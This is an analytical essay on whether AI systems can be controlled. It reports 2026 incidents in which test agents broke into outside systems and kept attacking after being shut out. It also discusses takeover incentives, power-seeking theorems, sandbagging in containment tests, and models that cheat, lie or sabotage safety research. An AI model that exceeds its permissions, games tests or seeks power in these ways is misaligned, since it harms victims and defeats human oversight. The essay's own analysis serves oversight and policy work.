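Being able to shut a system down doesn't help if its operators don't realise they need to. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission, but the company didn't shut the tests down until about seven weeks later. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios. The company could have stopped its agents throughout, but the people who saw the signs didn't understand how serious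 they were.

Rare failures are hard to find with spot checks. Someone who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six bad ones. After finding the fourth breach, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review. Reading one a minute would take a person about 77 working years, so Anthropic had Claude do it. The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but people's ability to observe AI now depends partly on how well another AI reviews the records.

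This failure exposes a gap in the argument from limited power, which depends on somebody opposing the system. Often nobody did. The Medicare agent didn't have to outwit the Australian government, because nobody there knew it had broken in. Mythos 5 tried and failed to find money for a phone number it needed to open an account, then found a way to do without one. The lack of money slowed it down, but nobody used the extra time to stop it.

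### Apollo's degrees of loss of control

It would be misleading to call these incidents a "loss of control" without saying how bad they were, because people use the phrase for everything from a minor malfunction to human extinction. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research reviewed 130 publications, picked out 12 concrete scenarios and compared them on two measures. Severity depends on how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They arrived at three degrees:

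- **Deviation:** the event causes some harm or inconvenience, but falls short of the economic damage that US agencies use to identify a national-level event.
- **Bounded loss of control:** the event causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** the event is permanent and as severe as possible, meaning that humanity dies out.

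The Medicare breach is a deviation. It exposed some non-public files, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept any access. The long delay doesn't make the breach persistent in Apollo's sense, because anyone who knew about it could easily have ended it.

The breaches at Anthropic's three organisations are also deviations. Stolen credentials and a database of real records are more serious than a list of file names, and the malicious package reached companies the model had no information about. But the registry removed the package automatically, and nothing suggests damage on a national scale.

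The Hugging Face intrusion was the most serious and persistent case, but on the known facts it was still a deviation. On 8 July, OpenAI finished rebuilding a system that its agents had misused, and the agents were back on the internet the same day. They kept attacking OpenAI's own network for days after Hugging Face had shut them out. Even so, both companies ended the intrusions without a disaster, so the incident fell well short of bounded loss of control.

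These ratings describe what happened, and the outcomes might have been worse if the agents had been pursuing a goal other than passing tests. By 19 July, some of them had administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, and nobody knows how much damage agents with a destructive aim could have done from there. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and suggests it might be the last one we get.

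The incidents also happened during hacking tests, which the Anthropic models and the agents that attacked Hugging Face took without the safeguards that protect released products. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked what its models did, so the public versions are probably safer than the incidents suggest. Anthropic also notes that the newest of its three models was the only one to stop when it realised its target was real. That fits Pope's expectation that AI will become easier to control, although three cases can't establish a trend.

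However, we only know about incidents that somebody found and disclosed. According to CNA, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that the company had chosen not to make the hijackings public.

People contained the known failures, or the failures ended without much damage, but control was neither automatic nor prompt. Hugging Face stopped its intruders quickly because it had good monitoring and staff who acted on the alarm, but two of Anthropic's victims and the Australian government had noticed nothing. A tier for low-power systems would therefore still need to require operators, at a minimum, to keep records, have someone with the authority to stop a run when an alarm goes off, and tell victims within days.

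## Can systems much more powerful than humans be controlled?

Hugging Face could shut out the agents that attacked it in July partly because they were disorganised and were mostly trying to pass a test. A system with more strategic power than the best-organised human groups would be far harder to defend against, and many researchers think nobody could control it. Their arguments are strong if the system resists control and has the freedom to act. It is much less settled whether it would resist and whether people would have to give it that freedom.

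### Five requirements for meaningful control

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) argues that a superintelligent AI would take power away from the people who built it, whereas a tool gives power to its user. The paper sets five requirements for "meaningful human control", which the table applies to an imaginary AI that runs a country's electricity grid.

| Requirement | What the grid's engineers must be able to do |
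|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Understand why the AI cut the power to a town |
| Goal modification | Make it put hospitals ahead of saving money |
| Behavioural boundaries | Keep it away from the controls of a nuclear plant |
| Decision override | Restore the town's power against its decision |
| Emergency shutdown | Switch it off when something goes wrong |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the authority to shut a system down and still have no acceptable way to run essential services without it. For example, if an AI balances the electricity grid and nobody remembers how to do it by hand, switching off the AI causes a blackout.

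The full list is demanding. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), researchers can now pick out individual features inside large commercial models but can't use them to explain the models' decisions. If comprehensibility requires such explanations, people already lack meaningful control over chatbots they can switch off whenever they like. Other definitions are less strict. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes one that defines control as people's ability to keep or regain control of a situation involving an AI, especially when they can't understand the system or instruct it in the normal way. By that definition, engineers who couldn't follow the grid AI's reasoning would still control it if they could always stop it safely.

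So a system can fail Aguirre's test without being powerful. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise concludes that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence. Anyone arguing that superintelligence can't be controlled therefore has to show that people would also be unable to limit, correct or stop it, and that its power would be the reason.

### Conflict, speed and competition

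*Control Inversion* offers three arguments, each of which depends on different premises. One is about conflict, and it has three steps:

1. Controlling the system would put people in conflict with it.
2. The system would be faster, more strategic and more capable than they are.
3. The more capable side wins in the end, whatever restrictions it started under.

People usually support the first step by arguing that nearly any goal gives a system a reason to avoid interference. An AI told to cure a disease can't do so if somebody switches it off or gives it another goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that a superintelligent system would have a strong incentive to prevent interference for this reason.

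The third step is more doubtful. A prisoner can be cleverer than every guard and still spend 20 years in a cell, because strategic power depends on resources and access as well as skill. But a prisoner who advises the governor and runs the prison's computers has a better chance of escaping. People would build a superintelligent system to use it, so its position would probably be more like the second prisoner's.

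*Control Inversion* applies the argument about speed even to a perfectly aligned system, since the argument doesn't require any conflict. It gives the example of a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of her company. If she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the company, or ten 40-hour work weeks. In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) explains that the staff mean well but can't wait for her, so they find bureaucratic ways around her and gradually take over her decisions. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds this "quite persuasive".

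Aguirre made a similar point in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one* (2025). Suppose you ask a system that runs 1,000 times faster than you to invent a fusion reactor. The design depends on whether you want 10 gigawatts or 100. If you take an hour to reply, the system waits the equivalent of 1,000 hours, about six weeks. Since thousands of such questions will come up, it will probably answer most of them itself, even if it is sincerely trying to please you.

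Checking the work afterwards has the same problem. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, imagined an AI with access to his bank account and email that did 20,000 things to make him money while he slept. If he spent a minute on each, he would need more than eight working weeks to review one night's work.

It seems right that control requires understanding and timely feedback, and that people can't supply enough of either to a much faster system. But the conclusion that people can't control such a system also assumes that it won't stop and wait for them. A company that closed whenever its chief executive slept would remain under her control. It would also lose its customers to companies that stayed open, so the argument about speed depends on the one about competition.

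The last argument is that commercial races, pressure to delegate and AI's potential to spread by itself would undermine good control measures even if somebody invented them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists three requirements for successful intervention: enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable means of stopping it. The Australian government could easily have removed OpenAI's agent from the Medicare portal, but it didn't have the information. A government that depended on AI for its security monitoring might lack all three.

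Competition makes loss of control more likely, but it doesn't make control impossible, because people could behave differently. Anthropic's pause in November is a small example of a company making a sacrifice that its competitors might not. *Control Inversion* calls the systems that developers are on track to build "fundamentally uncontrollable", but allows that developers might in theory reach controlled superintelligence by building formally verified systems with extreme care and expanding them gradually. It says this would require a nearly complete reversal of current practice. Its claim is therefore narrower than "fundamentally" suggests.

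### What undecidability proves

Some researchers believe that mathematics rules out control. In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published a proof that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. They concluded that nobody could guarantee that a superintelligence would stay contained.

The proof relies on a result by Alan Turing from 1936. Turing showed that no program can look at every other program and its input and always say correctly whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Now suppose that somebody claims to have a perfect harm checker. Take any harmless program T with input I, and write a new program that does two things:

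1. Run T on I.
2. If T stops, do something harmful.

The new program does harm exactly when T stops. A perfect harm checker can't exist, because we could use it to determine whether T stops, for any T and I, which Turing proved impossible.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that works for every program. People can still prove that some programs are safe, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. Similarly, no checker can decide for every program whether it will ever print the number 7, yet programmers easily write programs that never do, because they can choose to write programs they understand.

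A regulator could make the same choice by using a checker that labels each program "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and licensing only those labelled "safe". Turing's result means that the checker will sometimes return "don't know", so the regulator will reject some harmless programs, but it doesn't mean that any dangerous ones will be licensed.

The proof also applies to accounting software as much as to a superintelligence, so it can't explain why powerful systems would be harder to control than weak ones. And control doesn't always require prediction. Someone can shut a program off after an hour without knowing whether it would ever have stopped, although this doesn't help if the program can do the harm in ten minutes.

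The limited memory of real computers is not a good reason to dismiss the result. In principle, someone could decide what a machine with finite memory will do by checking its possible states, but even a kilobyte (8,192 bits) has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ of them. No one has proved that any large language model acting in the open world is safe, or even defined "harm" in a way that a proof could use. This is a serious practical problem and a better reason for worry than the theorem.

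### Toddlers, citizens and shareholders

The common comparison of humans controlling powerful AI to a toddler controlling an adult leaves out that humans build the AI. The comparison may be right that the gap in understanding would be huge. But a toddler who had chosen everything the adult ever read, tested the adult in a million situations, and kept a switch that could stop the adult's heart would have a much better chance of staying in control. The comparison becomes more apt if the AI gets its own money and computers, because it could then prevent humans from shutting it off.

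Toddlers have a lot of influence over their parents, and can get them out of bed at night by crying, because their parents care about them. Aguirre told Clearer Thinking that parents try hard to keep their children safe without being under their control, whereas employees may do what a chief executive says even if they disagree with her about everything. He thinks people will probably need superintelligence to be like a parent, because they can't control it as an executive controls employees. He compares controlling it to a fern controlling General Motors. The comparison is exaggerated, because people, unlike a fern, could notice at least some of what a superintelligence did and object to it.

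States and companies offer a more hopeful comparison. A government is more powerful than any one of its citizens, yet voters can remove it and judges can overrule it. Shareholders control companies whose engineering they couldn't explain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Micha Elsner, who has proposed the state as a model for controlling AI.

This comparison assumes that the stronger party is made of people. A president who orders the army to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will do it, and a company that breaks the law has employees who may report it. States also need taxpayers, and firms need customers and courts. An AI running as thousands of copies of itself might need none of these, or might need them only for a while.

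It also assumes that the two sides can understand each other. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks that citizens control a government partly by contesting what it does. To do this, they must be able to tell when it is interfering with them arbitrarily, which takes cognitive abilities similar to the government's. A voter can follow an argument about a new tax, at least with help from a newspaper, but might be unable to tell whether a superintelligence's plan for the economy was fair, even with the same help.

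Citizens often fail to control their states. People in a dictatorship are no less intelligent than the officials who rule them, but they can't easily organise. If control can fail even when both sides are equally intelligent, the analogy with states isn't very reassuring about superintelligence. It does suggest asking whether a superintelligence would depend on people and whether those people could refuse to cooperate, as well as how intelligent it would be.

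### Uncontrollable by definition

Tegmark's licensing scheme includes uncontrollability in its definition of superintelligence. If the word is used this way, the claim that superintelligence can't be controlled is true by definition, and no experiment could refute it. A system that far exceeded humans at everything but stayed under their control would not count as superintelligence.

Autonomy can raise the same problem. Aguirre describes it in the interview as the ability to keep acting without human input or oversight, and says that control requires that input or oversight. A fully autonomous system is then uncontrolled by definition. But a system that can act alone for a month could still have an operator who can stop it on any day.

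Grading by strategic power doesn't entirely avoid this. If a high-power system is one that can get its way against the best-organised human groups, it can presumably get its way when they try to switch it off. The claim that people can't control such a system is then nearly true by definition, at least if the system objects. To make the claim testable, we have to describe the system by its capability, which we could measure without first knowing whether people can control it:

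*If a system beats the best human groups at prediction, persuasion and long-term planning in tests, and people use it for important work in the real world, it will be able to defeat any limits its operators set, if it tries.*

This version of the claim could be false. A single system that met the description, did useful work, and tried hard for years to break its limits and failed would be strong evidence against it. The system must do useful work because otherwise a sealed computer with no outputs would refute the claim without helping anyone. The words "if it tries" separate what the system could do from what it would do.

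### Limiting power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI by limiting its power, however intelligent it becomes. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) develops a similar position in more detail. It argues that important breakthroughs depend on real-world tests, which take time no matter how fast the system thinks. Suppose a team needs 200 days of thinking and 100 days of laboratory tests to develop a new battery. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster would need only 0.2 days of thinking but still need 100 days of tests, so the project would take about a third as long.

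Institutions can also add delays, which would slow a superintelligent system more than they slow people. If an official takes 30 days to approve an experiment, a human team can spend that time thinking about the next one, while the AI would finish its thinking on the first morning and lose almost all of the 30 days. Even if the system manipulates someone into helping it, it still has to get past the technical and institutional checks on any transfer of control.

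The main objection, which the paper accepts, is that such checks can't stop an agent that bypasses them before anyone responds and acts the moment it gains control. This problem is typical of purely digital settings without a physical barrier, such as automated financial transfers or cloud systems that anyone with the right credentials can reconfigure. Companies also want to use AI in these settings. The paper recommends physical keys and rules that require several people to authorise an action.

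Several people are harder to fool than one, but only if they judge independently. If a system has an independent 10% chance of deceiving each of two key holders, it deceives both only 1% of the time. If both rely on the same forged report, it could deceive both close to 10% of the time. A system more persuasive than the best human groups would presumably look for something that convinced everyone at once.

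Limits on an AI system's power only work while people maintain them, and competition gives people a reason to remove them. A bank that lets its AI trade without waiting for approval will usually beat one that doesn't. Laws and regulations prevent many profitable activities, but it is harder to say whether they would work in a race between countries.

### Short-term tools against long-term planners

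In 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accepted that AI would become extremely capable, but doubted that it could outmanoeuvre people. They distinguished systems that pursue short-term goals, such as writing a program or finding a flaw in one, from systems that pursue their own goals over years. They argued that people could use the first kind as tools against the second.

This only works if long-term planning doesn't itself give the AI a decisive advantage. Barak and Edelman thought it wouldn't, because the world is too chaotic. A much better computer might let us forecast the weather a few days further ahead, but we still won't be able to predict whether it will rain on a Tuesday next spring. Wars and markets are similarly hard to predict. A human general with superhuman tools for logistics, hacking and intelligence might therefore do about as well as an AI general,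 since neither could see far ahead and both would have the same short-term skills.

The 2026 test results give this some support. AI systems are good at tasks that a computer can check and much weaker at judgement, so human strategy combined with AI tools looks stronger than AI alone. But developers are trying to improve AI's judgement, and the length of task that AI can finish has been growing quickly. A human general also takes time to read the tools' advice. If the AI general acts within a second and the human needs ten minutes, the human is at a disadvantage even with equal tools. Letting the tools act without waiting for the human would remove the delay, but it would also make them the kind of agent they were supposed to defend against.

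An opponent wouldn't need to predict the distant future anyway. It could gather money, allies and computers that would be useful whatever happened, just as a family saves without knowing what will go wrong. These resources would keep their value long after chaos had made detailed plans worthless.

Barak is now less optimistic. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi reports that Barak still wants people to keep control, using AI monitoring and aligned AIs that stay ahead of misaligned ones, but thinks they will quickly lose it on the current path. By thezvi's account, Barak's plan would require limiting how fast AI progresses, and Barak doesn't know a good way to do that. The 2022 argument therefore describes how people might keep control but doesn't show that they will.

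### Why would it try?

Carlsmith separates an AI system's ability to take over from its motive for doing so. Parents could take their children's savings at any time, but most don't. An AI able to defeat humanity might similarly prefer to cooperate because it liked the results of cooperating, feared what would happen if a takeover failed, or objected to the methods a takeover would require.

An example with invented numbers shows how these reasons interact. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, cooperation at 90 and a failed takeover at 0. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth 100p on average, so the AI will try only if p is above 0.9. With an even chance of success, it would cooperate.

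If the system becomes much more powerful, so that p rises to 0.99, an attempt is worth 99. That is better than 90, so the system tries to take over even though its values haven't changed. The main objection to taking comfort from the good behaviour of weaker systems is that greater power removes most of the risk of failure, which is one of their reasons for behaving well.

But if the system also dislikes deceiving and coercing people, by an amount worth 15, even a certain victory is worth only 85 to it, and it will never try. Carlsmith's point holds for systems like this one. It shows that the safety of a very powerful system would rest almost entirely on its values, but it does not establish that developers can instil the right ones.

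*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* mentions a proof by Turner and colleagues that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategies tend to gain and keep power. The intuition is that a system has more options if it stays switched on. Suppose a system can reach ten different outcomes if it stays on and only one if someone shuts it down. If each of the 11 outcomes is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, staying on is its best strategy in ten cases out of 11, or about 91%.

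Developers, however, train a system to follow instructions and reject versions that misbehave, rather than drawing its goals at random, and a system that has learned to accept shutdown may be one of the exceptions. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, disputes how much such theorems can establish about whether AI would disempower humanity. The theorems help explain why a badly chosen goal could be dangerous, but they don't show how often training produces one.

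*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that competition between AI systems is another reason for concern, because systems that don't prioritise gaining power are likely to lose influence to those that do. On this view, even if thousands of systems were well behaved, a few power-seeking ones could gradually displace them.

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces lectures that Paul Christiano gave in a personal capacity. Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that made ChatGPT possible, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He says current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. Punishing a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the chance of an AI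 takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

Christiano also thinks the attack on Hugging Face unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Both are differences in motive, so the attack can be read as worrying or reassuring. The agents had learned to break rules for a reward, but they hadn't learned to want power for itself.

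### Does an aligned system need controlling?

People might not need to control a superintelligence that reliably wanted what was good for them, but control also lets them correct mistakes. If developers got a superintelligence's values slightly wrong and nobody could change them, the error could become permanent. *Control Inversion* notes that governments have put enormous effort into systems for controlling their most powerful weapons, rather than just hiring trustworthy people to look after them.

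Giving an AI system good values might not be enough if people couldn't explain what they wanted. The computer scientist Conitzer imagines ants that could align humans with the ants' interests. The ants could ask us to leave their nest alone and bring sugar, but they couldn't tell us what to do about pesticides or climate policy, because they have no such concepts. A superintelligence would likewise have options that humans had never thought of and that didn't fit our concepts well. We could tell it to do what we would want if we understood those options, but we couldn't check whether it had got this right.

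An aligned system also has to be aligned with someone. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as a dilemma. A misaligned AGI might dominate humanity, but an AGI that obeyed a few people would give them unparalleled power. They could use it to take over covertly, or to manipulate whole populations into accepting them as leaders, and plausibly nobody can be trusted with that power. Aligning the system with everybody is also hard. Aguirre points to mathematical results showing that no method of combining many people's preferences can satisfy every condition people might reasonably want it to meet.

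AI developers disagree about whether humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. According to thezvi, Axios reported that executives at other companies said the view that it should was common inside Anthropic, and were pushing back against it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, rejects such a handover, and so does Barak. thezvi also opposes it, but thinks every alternative is at least as bad except not building superintelligence.

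Alignment could make control unnecessary, but only if developers got it right before they lost the ability to fix mistakes. Anyone relying on this argument needs more confidence in alignment than they would if they could still shut the system down.

### Which premise carries the disagreement?

Most people who expect superintelligence soon accept that it could defeat human efforts to restrain it. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues find this view among people who expect extinction and among those who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world. The optimists think that a robust way to control it will arrive in time. The paper's claim that "virtually all" such experts agree deserves some caution, because Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI and Conjecture, and ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence, but they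 base the claim on public statements by people on several sides, including leaders of AI companies.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) offers similar evidence from a small sample. It breaks speakers' views about AI risk into chains of reasoning, and finds 14 chains, from 12 speakers, in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. Only six chains, from four speakers, go directly from a gap in intelligence to a loss of control. More of these speakers worry about the system's goals than about its intelligence alone.

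For people who expect superintelligence soon, the most important premise is that developers will fail to give the system acceptable aims before it is too strong to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute an earlier premise, that people will let any system become that powerful. Both premises are much more controversial than the claim that a hostile system with superhuman skill and broad access would win.

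How often models break rules when they have a real chance of getting away with it could be evidence about their aims. If this became rarer as models got stronger, even without outside safeguards, it would support Pope's optimism about steering AI. If models broke rules less in obvious tests but just as often elsewhere, it would weaken the case for that optimism. Evidence about access is easier to collect, because regulators could record how many companies let AI spend money or change important systems without approval, and whether they withdraw that access after an accident.

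Experiments could also pit a capable model against people who try to contain it, with the model instructed to escape. But a clean record would prove less than it seems to. If a model had a 1% chance of escaping in each trial, it would still fail in all of 300 independent trials about 5% of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a model failed 300 times in a row, that would only just rule out a 1% risk at 95% confidence, and 1% is far too high for a system that runs in thousands of copies. The model might also fail on purpose, if it could tell it was being tested and would gain more by waiting.

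In another kind of experiment, a weaker model supervises a stronger one. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* reports that this works partially. The argument about speed and complexity would be somewhat weaker if supervision got only slightly worse as the capability gap between the models widened. A collapse in supervision beyond a certain gap would be a warning about where control might end.

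All of this evidence would come from systems weaker than the ones in dispute. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving told Reed (2026) that he expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, so methods that work now might not work afterwards. He thinks the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could succeed, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

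## Why might policy have most effect on systems of intermediate power?

Rules for weak AI systems can prevent only limited harm, while rules for systems that could defeat any government might be impossible to enforce. Intermediate systems, which are about as powerful as capable people or organisations, could do serious damage, but people might still be able to stop them. If so, a government with limited time and money should concentrate on these systems.

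*Four Phases of AGI* comes closest to stating this claim. It calls the moderately superhuman phase one of the more important ones for governance, for four reasons. Governments may still have time to plan good rules for it. The gap between outperforming one person and outperforming all of humanity may be wide. Shortages of data, hardware or electricity could slow progress during the phase. People would also have a chance, though no guarantee, of controlling such systems. The essay doesn't estimate how much policy could achieve in the other phases, so the argument that policy could achieve *most* in the middle is reconstructed from the work of several writers.

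### Which systems, or which years?

The claim could mean that rules should apply mainly to intermediate systems. It could also mean that governments should make their rules while intermediate systems are the strongest in existence, whichever systems those rules cover.

Suppose that in 2028, when the best systems are still intermediate, a government bans the development of strategically superhuman AI. The ban fits the timing reading but not the targeting one, because it doesn't restrict existing systems. If much stronger systems exist by 2040, and a government then starts to require a licence for any AI agent that can run a large company, that policy fits only the targeting reading.

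If the claim is about which systems to regulate, it depends on how much harm intermediate systems can do and how far rules can reduce it. If it is about when to regulate, it depends more on what governments know and what they can still enforce. Governments that act too early have little evidence about which rules would work and struggle to persuade anyone to accept the burden. If they wait until high-power systems exist, they may need the consent of whoever runs those systems, or of the systems themselves. Between those stages, they can point to real incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and still have the power to respond.

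### The argument in steps

The argument for concentrating on the middle has four steps:

1. A weak system can do only limited harm, so even perfect rules for it would prevent only limited harm.
2. A high-power system could do enormous harm, but it could also defeat attempts to enforce rules against it.
3. An intermediate system could do serious harm, and people could still detect and stop it.
4. Policy therefore prevents the most harm when it concentrates on intermediate systems.

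The reasoning resembles triage. A doctor with one free hour spends it on a patient whose survival depends on treatment, rather than on one with a sprained ankle or one who can't be saved.

The first step is true only of harm that a system does by itself, not of harm that people might do with it. A regulator would therefore be making a mistake if it moved all its virologists from weak systems to intermediate ones because the weak ones are "low-power".

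The second step conflates enforcement against a system with enforcement against its developer. Nobody could fine or imprison an AI that could defeat a government, but a government can stop a company from building one. The company needs offices, employees and a great many expensive chips before the system can exist. The comparison with triage fails for the same reason, because triage deals with patients who are already ill, and the high-power system hasn't been built yet. High-power systems may be beyond enforcement once they exist, but that is a reason to act against them earlier, which supports the timing reading much better than the targeting one.

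The break-ins of 2026 did limited damage, which gives the third step some support. But people often noticed them late, so the claim that people "could still detect" them rests partly on the hope that monitoring will improve.

Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth might still be wrong, because a tiny reduction in an enormous risk can be worth more than a large reduction in a moderate one. We therefore need rough estimates of the risks and of how much policy could reduce them.

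### An illustration with invented numbers

One way to compare the tiers is to multiply three quantities:

effect of policy = chance that the tier is reached × loss at stake × reduction in risk from policy

The last quantity is how much the probability of the loss falls, so 0.1 means a fall of ten percentage points. One unit of loss is the worst harm a low-power system could plausibly do by itself. All the numbers below are made up.

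| Tier | Chance reached | Loss at stake | Reduction in risk | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-power | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Intermediate | 0.8 | 50 | 0.1 | 4 |
| High-power | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

With these numbers, policy achieves eight times as much in the middle tier as in the top one. But if policy could reduce the top-tier risk by 0.01 instead of 0.001, its effect there would be 5, and the ranking would reverse. The effects in the two tiers are equal when the top-tier reduction is 0.008, and nobody can predict the effect of an AI law that precisely.

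The loss of 1,000 is just as arbitrary. Someone who cares a lot about future generations might think human extinction is a million times worse than anything a weak system could do. Then even a reduction of 0.001 would be worth 500, and the top tier would matter far more than the others.

The table also treats the tiers as separate, but a rule can affect more than one. Suppose a law requires developers of intermediate systems to protect their weights from theft, and this also lowers the top-tier risk by 0.005, because fewer groups can use stolen models to build something stronger. This adds 2.5 (0.5 × 1,000 × 0.005), for a total of 6.5.

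If most of the benefit comes from preventing disasters with high-power systems, the targeting reading is wrong. The timing reading is more robust. It could still be right in that case, because governments may be able to get that benefit only by acting before such systems exist.

### Getting safety research out of intermediate systems

Systems of intermediate power also matter because they could help make later systems safe. Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, people use AI that is still safe to improve safety methods, judge risks and restrain dangerous development, which lets them use more capable AI safely. He thinks disaster is likely if AI labour benefits only the first loop, at least if alignment is fairly hard and people do little to hold capabilities back.

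AI systems could help by running experiments on alignment, repairing insecure software so that a rogue AI could break into fewer computers, or watching for signs of such an AI. They might also design chips that show how people are using them, which would make an international agreement easier to verify.

Carlsmith uses "sweet spot" for the range in which AI systems can radically improve these defences but have no real option of disempowering humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If people can hold AI development back for only a limited time, he sees a case for spending that time in the sweet spot. Suppose a government can delay development for one year, and 1,000 people work on safety. If it uses the year before AI is much help, it gets 1,000 person-years of work. If it waits until AI makes each researcher five times as productive, it gets the equivalent of 5,000. If it waits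 longer still, the researchers will be relying on systems capable of taking over.

He doesn't consider this argument decisive. An early delay may make later ones easier, instead of using up a limited willingness to delay, because governments gain practice and set up the necessary institutions. He also thinks people are right to distrust anyone who rushes towards danger while promising to stop at the last moment.

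*The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024) gives a developer's version of the same idea. Sam Bowman leads a safety research group at Anthropic, but the piece gives his own view and doesn't commit the company to anything. It divides safety work into three chapters by how capable the best models are. The middle chapter, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", begins when models can roughly replace people in any remote job. At that point they aren't yet dramatically superhuman in most fields, and people can still loosely follow how they succeed. In the last chapter, models are broadly superhuman and act too fast for people to keep up. Bowman thinks that if developers haven't solved the main safety problems by then, they are unlikely to recover from major mistakes.

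On one view, alignment doesn't have to be perfect while AI systems have intermediate power. Developers wouldn't yet trust AI with the highest-stakes decisions, and they would probably catch bad behaviour before it became a global catastrophe. They would also need safeguards outside the model that could prevent serious harm even if the model were trying to cause it. One way to test these is to build small, deliberately misaligned systems and see whether the safeguards stop them. Most of this work has to happen before systems of intermediate power arrive.

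A model that can replace people in every remote job can replace AI researchers, so the model that does the planned safety research can also end the intermediate period, which Bowman accepts could happen abruptly. Evidence from 2026 suggests that capability research may benefit more than safety research, because AI was speeding up Anthropic's development while AI-designed evaluations for METR were useless. Carlsmith's practical worries include AI's help arriving unevenly in this way.

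He also has more basic worries. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad, and so fail to get good research out of a model capable of it. A model that wants power might do honest work on capabilities but sabotage safety work. Or any AI capable enough to help might already be capable enough to take over, in which case there is no sweet spot. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog also warns that, if models might sabotage research, developers would at best lose a great deal by being unable to trust their best tools, and at worst would trust them and miss the damage.

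*Bounded AI might be viable* suggests a way to create a sweet spot if one doesn't arise naturally. Developers would give a system the capabilities they need but leave out those that would make it dangerous in combination. For example, a system might be excellent at finding flaws in software but poor at persuasion and unable to keep to a plan for more than a day. This is more promising than hoping that systems become useful before they become dangerous. But the bounded system would have to be valuable enough to make up for the capabilities its developer gave up, and a competitor could always offer one without the bounds.

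The risk of a careless competitor is a reason for governments to be involved. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that each developer has its own most capable model and its own limit on what it can handle safely, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them staying within those limits. A careful company gains little from staying in the sweet spot if a careless one has already left it. A law can at least bind every developer in one country, and it could require them to devote a fixed share of their computation to safety work during this period.

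### Would a law arrive in time?

The period of moderately superhuman AI might end before a legislature could respond to it. The EU's AI Act took longer to come into force than some people expect this period to last.

*Four Phases of AGI* argues for a long gap between systems that can replace one person and systems that can beat a state. Large companies and governments employ hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of people, so the first kind of system may be many orders of magnitude short of the second. If an AI workforce started with the equivalent of one person and doubled every four months, it would take almost eight years to reach 10 million.

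But a developer would start with more than one copy. If it had enough chips to run 100,000 copies from the first day, the same growth would take it to 10 million in a little over two years. Better coordination between the copies, or better strategy, could shorten that further. The number of copies is also a crude measure of power, since a government doesn't get its way just by having more employees than its opponents.

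The best answer to this objection is that a legislature can pass a law before the middle period that lets an agency act within days when a test result or an incident triggers its powers. The European Commission can already restrict or recall a general-purpose model in this way. Passing the law beforehand changes the timing reading slightly, because the rules would still take effect in the middle period but lawmakers would have to start earlier.

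In September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held a forum in the US Capitol to discuss that kind of preparation. The Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports that participants considered which warning signs might show that AI was becoming more general and autonomous. They also looked for "no-regrets" actions, steps worth taking however AI develops. An example might be a list of the country's large data centres that names someone at each who can shut it down at any hour. The list would cost little, and an agency with emergency powers would need it.

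Preparation still requires politicians who see a reason to prepare. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes a scale from Level 0, knowing that serious people think there is a big problem, to Level 3, pushing for safety at some personal sacrifice. In its author's experience, meetings with senior policymakers typically started below Level 0. This is only one person's account, and some politicians may have since learned a good deal from the break-ins of 2026. But if the account is even roughly right, the slowest part of the process comes before anyone drafts a bill.

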